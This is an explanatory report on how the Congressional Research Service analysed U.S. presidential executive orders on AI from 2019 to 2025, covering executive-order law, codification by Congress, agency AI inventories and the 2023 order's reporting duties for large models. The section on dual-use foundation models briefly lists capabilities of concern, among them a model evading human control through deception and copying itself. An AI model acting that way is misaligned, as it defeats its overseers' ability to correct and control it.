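# Congressional Research Service analyses of presidential executive orders on AI, 2019 to 2025

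## What CRS does and what an executive order can do

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the nonpartisan research staff within the Library of Congress that works only for the U.S. Congress. Between 2019 and 2025, Presidents Donald Trump and Joe Biden made much of federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) by executive order (E.O.). An executive order is a signed, numbered presidential directive, addressed mainly to federal agencies, that rests on powers the President already has. CRS analysts explained those orders to the members of Congress who had to decide whether to write them into law, undo them, fund them or oversee how agencies carried them out. Much of that analysis depends on a few points of constitutional law that apply to any executive order.

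### A staff that informs and does not recommend

Congress created the forerunner of CRS in 1914 as a reference unit in its library, and for decades the unit mostly passed on facts and other people's research. In 1970 Congress gave it its present name and directed it to do more analysis of its own, because the executive branch knew more than Congress did. When the Congressional Research Service (2011) described its role, the executive branch had more than 2.75 million employees and CRS had about 675. CRS argued that Congress, though independent in theory, could become a captive of the executive branch if that branch could control what Congress knows. The problem is acute with executive orders because the White House and the agencies can write them without Congress.

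Under the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, CRS must work "without partisan bias", and the Librarian of Congress must allow it "complete research independence". Its duties include helping committees judge whether a proposal is worth enacting, estimate the probable results of the proposal and its alternatives, and compare other ways of reaching the same results. CRS does not say which alternative Congress should choose, because it would soon lose one side's trust if it endorsed the other side's bill. Members of every party have an equal claim on its staff and need a source with no interest in how they vote.

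This is why CRS products often end with a list of things Congress "may" do. *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (Congressional Research Service, 2023), written by two defence analysts, ends its account of Biden's 2023 order by noting that Congress may consider writing parts of it into statute or revoking them. The analysts express no preference, so members have to judge which is wiser from the facts supplied.

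The Congressional Research Service (CRS) publishes most of this analysis in four kinds of product, which its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2020* defines. A Report is a comprehensive study, an In Focus is a two-page overview or primer, an Insight is a short analysis of a current topic, and a Legal Sidebar briefly examines a recent development in the law. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue of CRS's AI products, shows how the service uses each kind. Report R46795 surveys AI policy in general, and Report R47843 goes through the 2023 order. Three Insights each examine one aspect of that order, either privacy, law enforcement or defence. An In Focus introduces generative AI, and a Legal Sidebar deals with generative AI and copyright.

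For most of its history, CRS wrote its analyses for Congress alone, and members decided whether anyone else saw them. Some reports circulated widely anyway, and companies sold access to others. Congress changed the rule in March 2018 with section 154 of Public Law 115-141, now the U.S. Code's *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports* (2018). The section requires a free public website for CRS's Reports and its products on appropriations, but only encourages publication of other nonconfidential products.

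The Librarian of Congress announced the site in *Trending* (Library of Congress, 2018). It opened on September 18, 2018 with 627 reports, all from January 2018 or later, and transparency advocates complained that this fell short of the law (Roll Call, *Public-Facing Congressional Research Reports Site Launches to Criticism*, 2018). The Library added the In Focus and Insight series the next spring (Library of Congress, *New CRS Content Now Online*, 2019). In March 2025 it also made CRS products searchable on Congress.gov, its legislative website, with links between bills and related products (Ferguson, *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov*, 2025).

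CRS's public collection was barely in place when Trump signed the first AI order in February 2019, and it still contains only part of what CRS tells Congress. In fiscal 2020, the staff wrote 2,575 confidential memoranda for individual requesters, compared with 1,325 new products for general distribution. Analysts and attorneys often use confidential memoranda to answer narrow questions about the legal implications of a statute, a bill or an executive action, so some of CRS's most pointed advice on the AI orders may never have been shared beyond the office that requested it.

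CRS's public products can also go out of date, which matters here because a President can cancel an executive order overnight. CRS marks each product as new, updated or archived, and its *About Site & FAQs* warns that an archived product was current only when CRS published it.

### Where an order gets its force

The standard CRS report on the law of executive orders is R46738, which does not discuss AI. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, defines executive orders as written instruments a President can use to issue directives to shape policy. The definition is broad because the law does not provide a more precise one. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them, though courts and scholars have long accepted that the power exists.

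What an executive order can do depends on its authority, which must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress for the order to have legal effect. Orders that rely on the Constitution tend to concern the military or foreign relations. When President Truman desegregated the armed forces in 1948, for instance, he cited his position as commander in chief. Few domestic orders rely on the Constitution alone, and most use power that Congress has delegated to the President by statute.

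The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 shows how delegation works. It lets the President direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. The President may require companies to prioritise certain contracts, but may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. In April 2020 Trump made such a finding for meat and poultry and gave the contract powers to the Secretary of Agriculture. Biden's 2023 AI order used the act to require reports from developers of powerful models.

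Without a statute of that kind, an order has little direct effect on anyone outside government. Richards cites a 1957 House committee study, which found that executive orders generally govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals only indirectly. The President can tell a department to list the AI systems it uses, but needs existing authority over companies, from the Constitution or Congress, to place a duty on one.

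Courts test disputed orders against a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which has had more lasting influence than the majority opinion. Truman had ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. Jackson wrote that a President is strongest when acting with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, because he then has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on events. When a President acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the matter. Truman's seizure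 fell into this last category because Congress had provided other ways to take over plants and he had used none of them.

The same reasoning limits the President's control over spending. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit struck the order down in 2018 because the Constitution gives the President no spending power and Congress had not delegated the power to add new conditions to grants. An executive order therefore cannot appropriate money for an AI programme. It can only direct funds that Congress has provided, within the terms Congress set. An order also cannot expand the authority a statute gives an agency, so an agency that lacks authority to license AI models, for example, cannot gain it from an order.

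A valid executive order stays in force after the President who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone with the power to change it does so. The next President has that power and can use it by issuing another order, without a vote or consultation. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in 2009.

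*Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, a CRS In Focus, quotes an adviser to George W. Bush who described an executive order as something that successors "have to repeal or live with". Signing an order does not guarantee that its goal will be met. The In Focus gives the example of Obama's 2009 order on closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which remained open.

### Orders, statutes, rules, memoranda and plans

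Several other documents shape federal AI policy, and their legal force is easy to confuse. A statute must pass both houses of Congress and then receive either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It can create powers, impose duties on the public and authorise spending, and only a later statute can change it.

An agency's authority to issue a rule comes from a statute. The agency must normally follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which in most cases means publishing a draft and taking comments. A court can set the rule aside if the agency skipped these steps. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is exempt from the act, so opponents of an executive order often sue the agency that carries it out.

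The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, often uses numbered memoranda to tell agencies how to carry out presidential policy. These memoranda do not by themselves regulate the public, and OMB can replace them with new ones. A policy plan has even less force, because it states what an administration intends and binds nobody until an order, rule, memorandum or statute puts it into effect.

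Revoking an executive order can leave in place the rules and policies that agencies adopted under it. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also instructed OMB and the agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that had implemented them. After an AI order is revoked, officials still have to find what agencies built on it and decide what to keep.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has advised that other forms of presidential directive can have the same legal effect as an executive order, though some statutes require a particular form.

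### What Congress can do about an order

According to the 2023 Insight on defence, Congress can codify all or part of the order, revoke it by statute, oversee the agencies, or appropriate money for the work. Richards adds that Congress can also refuse to fund the work.

Codification is the only one of these that protects an order's content from the next President. Congress codified sanctions on Russia that had begun as executive orders, and a President who wants to end them must now follow the statute's procedure and meet its conditions. Congress can also ratify an order after the fact when the President's authority to issue it was in doubt. In *United States v. Alaska* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified a 1923 order creating a petroleum reserve, whether or not the President had the authority to include submerged lands in it.

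Congress can revoke by statute an order that the sitting President wants to keep. A 1993 act, for example, provided that an order setting up a fetal tissue bank "shall not have any legal effect". Such repeals are difficult because the President can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A President who agrees with Congress can revoke the order without a statute. Richards cites one estimate that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. A repeal should constrain later Presidents more than a presidential revocation does, because a President who reissued the order would be defying Congress and, under Jackson's framework, acting with power at its "lowest ebb".

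Congress cannot revoke an order that rests on a power the Constitution gives to the President alone, such as the recognition of foreign governments, but it can still decline to fund the order's implementation. The Supreme Court observed in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) that a President who recognises a country cannot build an embassy there without an appropriation.

Congress can therefore refuse to fund orders that it cannot repeal, and it can do so in a large spending bill that a President is reluctant to veto. The order formally remains in effect, but the work stops. The drawback is that Congress has to keep renewing the prohibition. To block a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt had authorised by order in 1943, it put the same prohibition into one appropriations law after another, and Richards lists a dozen between 1997 and 2009. Congress can also support an order by granting funds, which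 no order can do. This may have more effect than members intend, since the Supreme Court has treated appropriations that acknowledged an order's effects as ratifying it.

Oversight does not change the order, but it requires no new law or presidential consent. A committee can ask an agency whether it met a deadline and call its officials to explain if it did not. CRS has a small statutory role in this. When a committee authorises CRS to act as its agent, CRS may request documents from a department, and the department must comply. Without such inquiries, members deciding whether to codify or fund an order would have to rely on the executive branch's own account of how the order was working.

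Congress can strengthen a President's claim to a power by leaving its use unchallenged for a long time. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a President's withdrawal of public land, though no statute specifically authorised it, partly because Congress had let at least 252 similar orders stand. Congress later passed a law removing that implied power. Richards notes that courts seldom find such acquiescence.

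The table lists the AI orders from 2019 to 2025. The CRS products come from CRS's catalogue as of February 12, 2025, so later orders have no CRS entry. The titles of the three July 2025 orders match those in the law firm Saul Ewing's *Current Administration Executive Actions*. E.O. 14110 is dated October 30, 2023, but the Insight on defence misprints the day as October 20.

| E.O. | Date | Title | Main CRS product |
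|---|---|---|---|
| 13859 | February 11, 2019 | Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence | R46795, *Artificial Intelligence: Background, Selected Issues, and Policy Considerations* |
| 13960 | December 3, 2020 | Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government | R46795 |
| 14110 | October 30, 2023 | Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence | R47843, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* |
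| 14148 | January 20, 2025 | Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions | IN12458, *Artificial Intelligence: CRS Products* |
| 14179 | January 23, 2025 | Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence | IN12458 |
| 14318 | July 23, 2025 | Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure | – |
| 14319 | July 23, 2025 | Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government | – |
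| 14320 | July 23, 2025 | Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack | – |
| 14363 | November 24, 2025 | Launching the Genesis Mission | – |
| 14365 | December 11, 2025 | Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence | – |

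## From order to statute: the 2019 and 2020 orders

Trump signed E.O. 13859, on American leadership in AI, in February 2019 and E.O. 13960, on the government's own use of AI, in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service covered both in Report R46795, a survey of AI policy by the science and technology analyst Laurie Harris, dated May 19, 2021. By then Congress had written the 2019 order's main programme into law.

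### Two paragraphs in a wide survey

R46795 is more than 40 pages long and also covers machine learning methods, research funding, jobs, technical standards and bias. Its section on executive orders has two paragraphs, one on each order. Harris mentions the orders again briefly when describing what agencies do with AI.

E.O. 13859 established the American AI Initiative, a government-wide effort to promote AI research and development. It directed agencies to open federal data, models and computing resources to AI developers, reduce barriers to the use of AI, help develop technical standards and train workers. It also called for an action plan on AI and national security. The heads of research agencies had to consider AI a priority when preparing their budget requests to Congress.

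E.O. 13960 set nine principles for AI that agencies design, buy or use. The AI should be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

CRS calls these principles broad and notes that more concrete plans might follow from a roadmap for policy guidance, which OMB had to produce by June 2021. The order also directed agencies to recruit more AI experts and publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Outsiders could more easily check whether an agency had published its inventory than whether its systems were "purposeful".

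CRS does not seem to have published a separate analysis of either order when Trump signed it. Its catalogue of AI products, last updated on November 20, 2026, includes none devoted to either order and no longer lists R46795, which came out 27 months after the 2019 order. The catalogue is selective, however, and CRS may also have advised members in confidential memoranda. CRS did publish a separate report on Biden's 2023 order.

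### What Congress wrote into law

Congress has passed few laws on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Report R48555, found that members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017 and that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were provisions in appropriations or defence authorisation acts.

CRS considers the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 arguably the most expansive of these laws. Congress passed it as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. It codified the American AI Initiative and gave it a permanent structure, including a coordinating office in the White House, an interagency committee and an advisory committee of outside experts. The act also went well beyond the 2019 order. For example, it directed the National Science Foundation to support a network of AI research institutes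 and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

Congress codified the initiative without enacting the order's text. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed the AI duties then in force in *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). Several still came from E.O. 13859 itself, such as reviewing federal data for wider release and giving AI projects priority on the government's high-performance computers. Those duties would lapse if a President revoked the order, but the initiative, its office and its committees would continue under the statute.

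Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020 in the same month that Trump signed E.O. 13960. The act required OMB to send agencies guidance on using AI, and required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to create or update a job category for AI work. It also codified an existing agency programme, the AI Center of Excellence, which the General Services Administration had set up in 2019 to help other agencies adopt AI.

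Two years later, Congress made the inventory a statutory requirement through the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. The act directed OMB to require every agency head outside the Defense Department to keep an inventory of current and planned AI uses. E.O. 13960 goes further than the law by also requiring agencies to check the systems they list against the order and to fix or retire those that fall short. GAO's summary of the statutory inventory duty mentions only preparing, sharing and publishing the lists.

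The statutory duties also expire. According to GAO, the inventory requirement runs for five years from February 2023, the American AI Initiative ends in January 2031, and the duty to run the Center of Excellence ended in December 2025. GAO lists no end date for the inventory duty in E.O. 13960. From early 2028, unless Congress renews the law, the inventory will depend on an order that a President can revoke and a memorandum that OMB can replace.

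Until then, agencies publish their lists under several authorities. The page for the Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* cites both the Advancing American AI Act and the order. The order exempts independent regulatory agencies, and the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* instead cites the AI in Government Act and a 2025 OMB memorandum.

In R46795, CRS suggested that Congress might decide to pass no more AI legislation for the moment and focus on overseeing the 2020 act. That oversight, together with the work begun under the two orders, could provide better information for later laws. Or Congress might decide that AI was developing too quickly to wait. The case for waiting depended on agencies producing reliable information, and the inventory was the main test of whether they would.

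### Counting the government's AI

Before E.O. 13960, the government had no comprehensive list of its AI projects. CRS relied on a February 2020 study commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The researchers searched public information about 142 agencies, excluding those with 400 or fewer employees and active military and intelligence organisations. They found 157 uses at 64 agencies, or 45% of the agencies searched. Agencies had built 84 of these uses themselves. The count included uses that agencies had only considered, and it missed any that they had not made public.

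The order required each agency to list its unclassified, non-sensitive uses of AI every year in a common format, with exceptions for defence and national security systems. GAO examined the results for fiscal 2022 at 23 large civilian agencies in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, such as analysing drone photographs and choosing specimens for planetary rovers to study, and three reported none. The agencies said they were already using AI in about 200 of these cases.

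The agencies' inventories were also unreliable. Only five of the 20 agencies gave complete information for every use, and some did not say whether a project was planned or already running. Two listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

According to CRS, agencies had reported more than 1,990 current and planned AI uses by January 23, 2025, not counting retired ones. CRS notes concerns about how complete and accurate the inventories were. Agencies could leave out sensitive law enforcement uses and common commercial products, and the advisory committee that Congress created in 2020 had recommended narrowing these exceptions. R48555 misprints E.O. 13960 as "13906" in its discussion of the inventories, and R46795 once misprints E.O. 13859 as "18539", so searches for the correct numbers will miss those mentions.

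OMB published the completed 2025 inventory on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, with 447. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. About half of all uses, 1,818, were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026).

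The total's growth rate depends on which 2024 figure is used. Both outlets put the increase at 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. CRS's figure of 1,990 would make the increase about 81%. Different cut-off dates and the treatment of retired uses may explain the differences.

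Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. When FedScoop asked the Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter whether agencies were using more AI or just reporting it better, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA reported 425 uses, up roughly 2,260% in a year, which means it had listed only about 18 in 2024. Yet GAO had found that NASA and the Commerce Department reported the most uses of any agency in fiscal 2022. NASA is unlikely to have dropped most of its AI and then resumed using it, so its changing totals probably reflect what its staff chose to list more than how much AI it used.

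Members of Congress can use the inventory to find systems worth asking about, but should be wary of using it to measure growth. Brookings points out that agencies report on themselves, that some offices are unsure what to include, and that OMB's consolidated lists for 2023 and 2024 lacked identifiers for tracking projects from year to year. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

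### Whether agencies carried the orders out

Trump's 2019 order also led to OMB memorandum M-21-06, issued in November 2020, on how agencies should regulate AI outside the government. The memorandum set out ten principles on matters such as risk assessment, fairness and transparency. Agencies had to submit plans by May 17, 2021, listing their legal authority over AI, the information they collected from regulated companies, any regulatory barriers to AI, and the rules they were considering. R46795 came out two days after that deadline but still describes the plans as due, so it does not identify which agencies had complied.

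Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) examined compliance from outside government. GAO's 2023 audit then examined the duties agency by agency and found that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had never told agencies which of them M-21-06 covered. GAO recommended that the office send them a list, and the office disagreed. In 2024, the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior told GAO that they expected to finish their plans that December, about three and a half years late.

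Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the applicable duties that GAO checked, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. The Commerce Department had produced the plan for technical standards that followed from the 2019 order, but OMB had not issued the guidance on using AI that the AI in Government Act required. Putting that duty into law had protected it from revocation, but OMB did not issue the guidance until March 2024, more than three years after Congress passed the act.

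GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that 15 of them correct their inventories. CRS reported that 31 were still open in May 2025, and GAO counted the same number that July. Only OMB, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Transportation had completed any. An agency may have acted on a recommendation that remains open. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, sent GAO a newer inventory, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

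One of the four completed recommendations concerned a roadmap that E.O. 13960 required and OMB had not published. OMB argued that Biden's 2023 order made the roadmap unnecessary because it listed OMB's tasks and deadlines. GAO accepted this in July 2024 and marked the recommendation as implemented, but Trump revoked the 2023 order six months later. A committee checking only GAO's list would see the recommendation as complete, although the order that had satisfied it was no longer in force.

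The 2019 and 2020 orders were still in force. GAO identified 94 current AI requirements with government-wide effect as of July 2025, and its appendix attributes 13 of them to E.O. 13859 and three to E.O. 13960. None comes from M-21-06, because GAO counted only requirements with continuing or future deliverables. OMB's April 2025 guidance also told agencies buying AI to identify risks to the nine principles.

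Some of the surviving duties had little practical meaning. E.O. 13859 still required a White House committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker on AI and employment. The Office of Science and Technology Policy told GAO that the council no longer existed, but GAO kept the duty on its list because nobody had revoked the order.

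## Duties, deadlines and compelled reporting: the 2023 order

President Biden signed E.O. 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. CRS covered it much sooner and more fully than it had the 2019 order, publishing a full report by November 17 and three Insights over the next ten weeks.

The 2023 order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and consists mostly of tasks for agencies. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Report R47843, 2024), the science policy analyst Laurie Harris and the cybersecurity specialist Chris Jaikaran condense the order into a reference table. They count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities across eight policy areas.

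### The order as a set of tables

Each policy area has its own table, with a row for each task. The row lists the requirement, the lead agency and any supporting agencies, the due date, the section of the order and sometimes a note. For example, the row for section 4.6 shows that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had until July 26, 2024, to report to the President on powerful AI models whose weights, the numbers that help determine a model's outputs, are widely available.

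| Policy area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 27 | Energy Department to develop tools for testing AI models for security risks, by July 26, 2024 |
| Innovation and competition | 21 | National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of a shared AI research resource, by January 28, 2024 |
| Worker support | 4 | Labor Department to publish best practices for employers, by April 27, 2024 |
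| AI bias and civil rights | 9 | Housing department to issue guidance on AI in housing decisions, by April 27, 2024 |
| Consumer protection | 9 | Education Department to develop guidance on AI in education, by October 29, 2024 |
| Privacy | 6 | National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on evaluating privacy technologies, by October 29, 2024 |
| Federal use of AI | 29 | OMB to issue guidance to agencies, by March 28, 2024 |
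| International leadership | 6 | Commerce Department to plan global work on AI standards, by July 26, 2024 |

The 111 rows differ greatly in the amount of work they cover. One row, for section 4.1(a), covers two new companion guides to existing federal frameworks, a programme of benchmarks for auditing AI, and test environments. Another covers a review by the Office of Personnel Management of the job description for civil engineers. Researchers at Stanford divided the order more finely and counted 150 requirements, so any completion rate for the order depends on which list it uses.

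Harris and Jaikaran write that the tables contain only requirements with explicit deliverables and due dates, but 11 of the 111 rows have no date. Other undated tasks, such as advice to the Small Business Administration on helping small firms use AI, appear only in short paragraphs below the tables.

Those paragraphs also contain everything the order asked of independent regulators. Biden encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider rules on fair competition in AI, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider how AI could help block unwanted robocalls. He could encourage these regulators but not direct them, because the order's definition of "agency" excludes them. A reader who used only the tables would miss these requests, which mattered to private industry because these bodies, unlike most of the agencies in the tables, write rules for it.

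The tables contain at least one wrong date. They list the Justice Department's report on AI in the criminal justice system as due on October 29, 2023, the day before Biden signed the order. The same row gives a deadline of 365 days, so the correct date is October 29, 2024.

Harris and Jaikaran did not fix that error when they updated the CRS report on April 3, 2024, and they changed little else. They replaced a reference to OMB's draft guidance on agencies' use of AI with one to the final version, memorandum M-24-10, and removed the deadline for public comments on the draft. By then, 30 of the due dates in the tables had passed, but the update does not show which ones the agencies had met.

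OMB met one of the order's deadlines exactly, issuing M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, 150 days after the order. The order had specified much of what the memorandum must contain, including minimum safeguards for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum's release triggered further deadlines, including 60 days for large agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI governance board or an equivalent. The memorandum was also based on the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, so OMB would still have to issue some guidance to agencies if a President revoked the order.

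### Reports from model developers

Most rows in CRS report R47843 describe work that one part of the government does for another. Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), applied to private companies by giving the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

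The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities.

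Companies had to report continuously on their training activities, on who held a model's weights, and on how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government published guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

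A company cannot be sure before training what a model will be able to do, but it can estimate how much computation the training will take. The order therefore used a compute threshold until Commerce set its own conditions. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

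The reporting threshold for clusters was based on speed. It covered machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer because they don't reach full speed.

Harris and Jaikaran note that the threshold exceeded "most models in use". In a footnote, they quote researchers who thought no model trained to date had reached it, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it. The duty may still have had some immediate effect, because it covered companies that intended to build such models. The wording fits this awkwardly, though, because the interim threshold refers to a model that "was trained" with that much computation.

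AI companies reached the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 18 months. In Report R48555, dated June 2025, the Congressional Research Service cited an analysis from the previous month which found that numerous models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations and one, xAI's Grok-3, with more than 10^26. By then the order was no longer in effect, and its reporting duty had ended with it. The European Union's AI Act, which was still in force, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks.

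According to CRS, regulating the technology directly might make oversight more targeted, but a fixed rule might miss new risks even in the short term because AI changes so fast. Section 4.2 partly addressed the second concern by directing Commerce to update the conditions regularly. Updates would have kept the computing threshold current, but they would not have shown that computation was a good measure of danger.

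### Whether the Defense Production Act reached that far

Biden cited the Defense Production Act as a whole for these reports, without naming a provision. That may be why two defence analysts at the Congressional Research Service, Alexandra Neenan and Kelley Sayler, wrote only that section 4.2 "most likely" used Title VII of the act, which allows the government to compel companies to provide information (Insight IN12286, December 2023).

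The Congressional Research Service also quoted a commentator who called the order's use of the Defense Production Act a "surprising move" because Presidents typically use the act during national emergencies. It replied in one sentence that the Biden administration had already invoked the act in support of national defence, and linked to a decision about engines and other military technology. That decision was made under Title III, which concerns support for industrial production, so it shows that Biden had used the act for ordinary defence needs, but not that he had used it to demand information from software companies.

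The order and the rest of the Insight offer a better argument for compelled reporting. Biden said the reports were meant to verify that safe and reliable AI would remain available, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. In its 2022 strategy, which Neenan and Sayler quote, the Pentagon planned to be a "fast-follower" of commercial AI where the market was leading. If the military is going to depend on privately built models, the government has a defence reason to know who is building them and how well they are protected.

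The objection is also weaker than it first appears, because it concerns how Presidents have usually used the act. In the Insight's quotation, the commentator did not argue that the law requires an emergency. Elsewhere in section 4.2, Biden did rely on a declared emergency, an existing one over malicious cyber activity. He used it and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to order Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

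Neenan and Sayler did not consider how a court would rule on the reporting duty. Under Justice Jackson's framework, the ruling would depend largely on whether Title VII covers continuous reporting about products a company has not yet built. If it does, Biden acted with Congress's authority and his position was strong. A member of Congress who wanted the reports to continue could avoid the question by writing the duty into a new statute.

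### Deadlines that ran from other deadlines

Many of the dates in R47843 fall 90, 180 or 270 days after October 30, 2023. Others depend on when an agency finished an earlier task. Section 4.5 of the order, on labelling AI-generated content, has the longest chain of these dependent deadlines.

Commerce had 240 days to report on the available methods of labelling synthetic content, detecting it and tracing its origin. It then had 180 days to write guidance on using those methods, and OMB had another 180 days after that to instruct agencies on labelling and authenticating their own digital content. Harris and Jaikaran list the three deadlines as June 26, 2024, December 23, 2024 and June 21, 2025.

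The sequence was reasonable, since OMB could hardly tell agencies which labels to use before anyone had studied which ones worked. But the schedule ran for 600 days, and Biden had only 448 days left in his term when he signed the order, so the last step depended on the next President keeping it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, five months before OMB's instructions were due. A further task, considering whether to write the labelling guidance into federal purchasing rules, had no deadline.

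The printed dates in a chain are also less firm than they look, because they hold only if each agency finished on its last permitted day. If Commerce had delivered its report two months late, each later deadline would have moved by two months, but the dates in the table would have stayed the same.

Four other rows in R47843 list tasks due after the order was revoked. Three were due on January 22, 2025, two days after the revocation: security reviews of federal data that could help someone build weapons, a report on AI standards abroad, and a report on risks to infrastructure that crosses borders. The fourth, the creation of at least four new AI research institutes, was due in April 2025. The tasks in the remaining 95 dated rows were due while the order was in force, so the revocation came too late to cancel most of the order's one-off tasks. It had more effect on continuing duties, such as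 the reports from model developers.

### Defence, policing and privacy

The first of the three Insights, IN12286 on defence, lists the Pentagon's new tasks, including a trial of AI for finding and fixing weaknesses in national security software and a contract for a study of AI and biological risks. It dates the order ten days too early, so any deadline counted from that date would also be ten days early.

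The Insight also raises a concern about military purchasing. The analyst Michael Klare had argued that poor red-team results might deter the Defense Department from buying a company's models, although the order did not forbid such purchases. GAO had found in June 2023 that the department lacked department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, so its buyers would have had little direction on how to respond to poor results.

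*Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Congressional Research Service Insight IN12289 by the domestic security specialist Kristin Finklea, begins with how police use AI, including facial recognition, cameras that detect weapons, and models that predict where crime will occur. Critics worry that biased data produces biased systems, and that officers who trust the software may ignore evidence that contradicts it.

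The order directed the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of civil rights laws where AI is involved, report on AI in criminal justice, and review whether the Justice Department could investigate officers whose use of AI violated people's rights. For state and local police, it called only for recommendations.

Finklea asks Congress to consider whether criminal justice needs its own AI standards, and whether police forces and other bodies that receive federal grants should have to meet AI requirements. Congress is better placed than the President to attach such conditions to grants, as the courts showed when they struck down Trump's 2017 order on sanctuary cities. Finklea expects the debate over facial recognition to continue, and advises members overseeing police AI to look at the work on industry standards under the 2023 order as well as its provisions on law enforcement.

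In the Congressional Research Service Insight *The AI Executive Order and Considerations for Federal Privacy Policy* (IN12308, 2024), Meghan Stuessy asks whether agencies' roles and responsibilities have kept pace with technology. She explains that the Privacy Act of 1974 protects records that agencies maintain but does not treat private data brokers as agencies, even though agencies buy personal information from them. The order directed OMB to identify what agencies buy and evaluate how they handle it. Stuessy found it unclear whether OMB would have to reveal where the information came from. R47843 gives no due date for either task, so a congressional committee could not cite a missed deadline if OMB did nothing.

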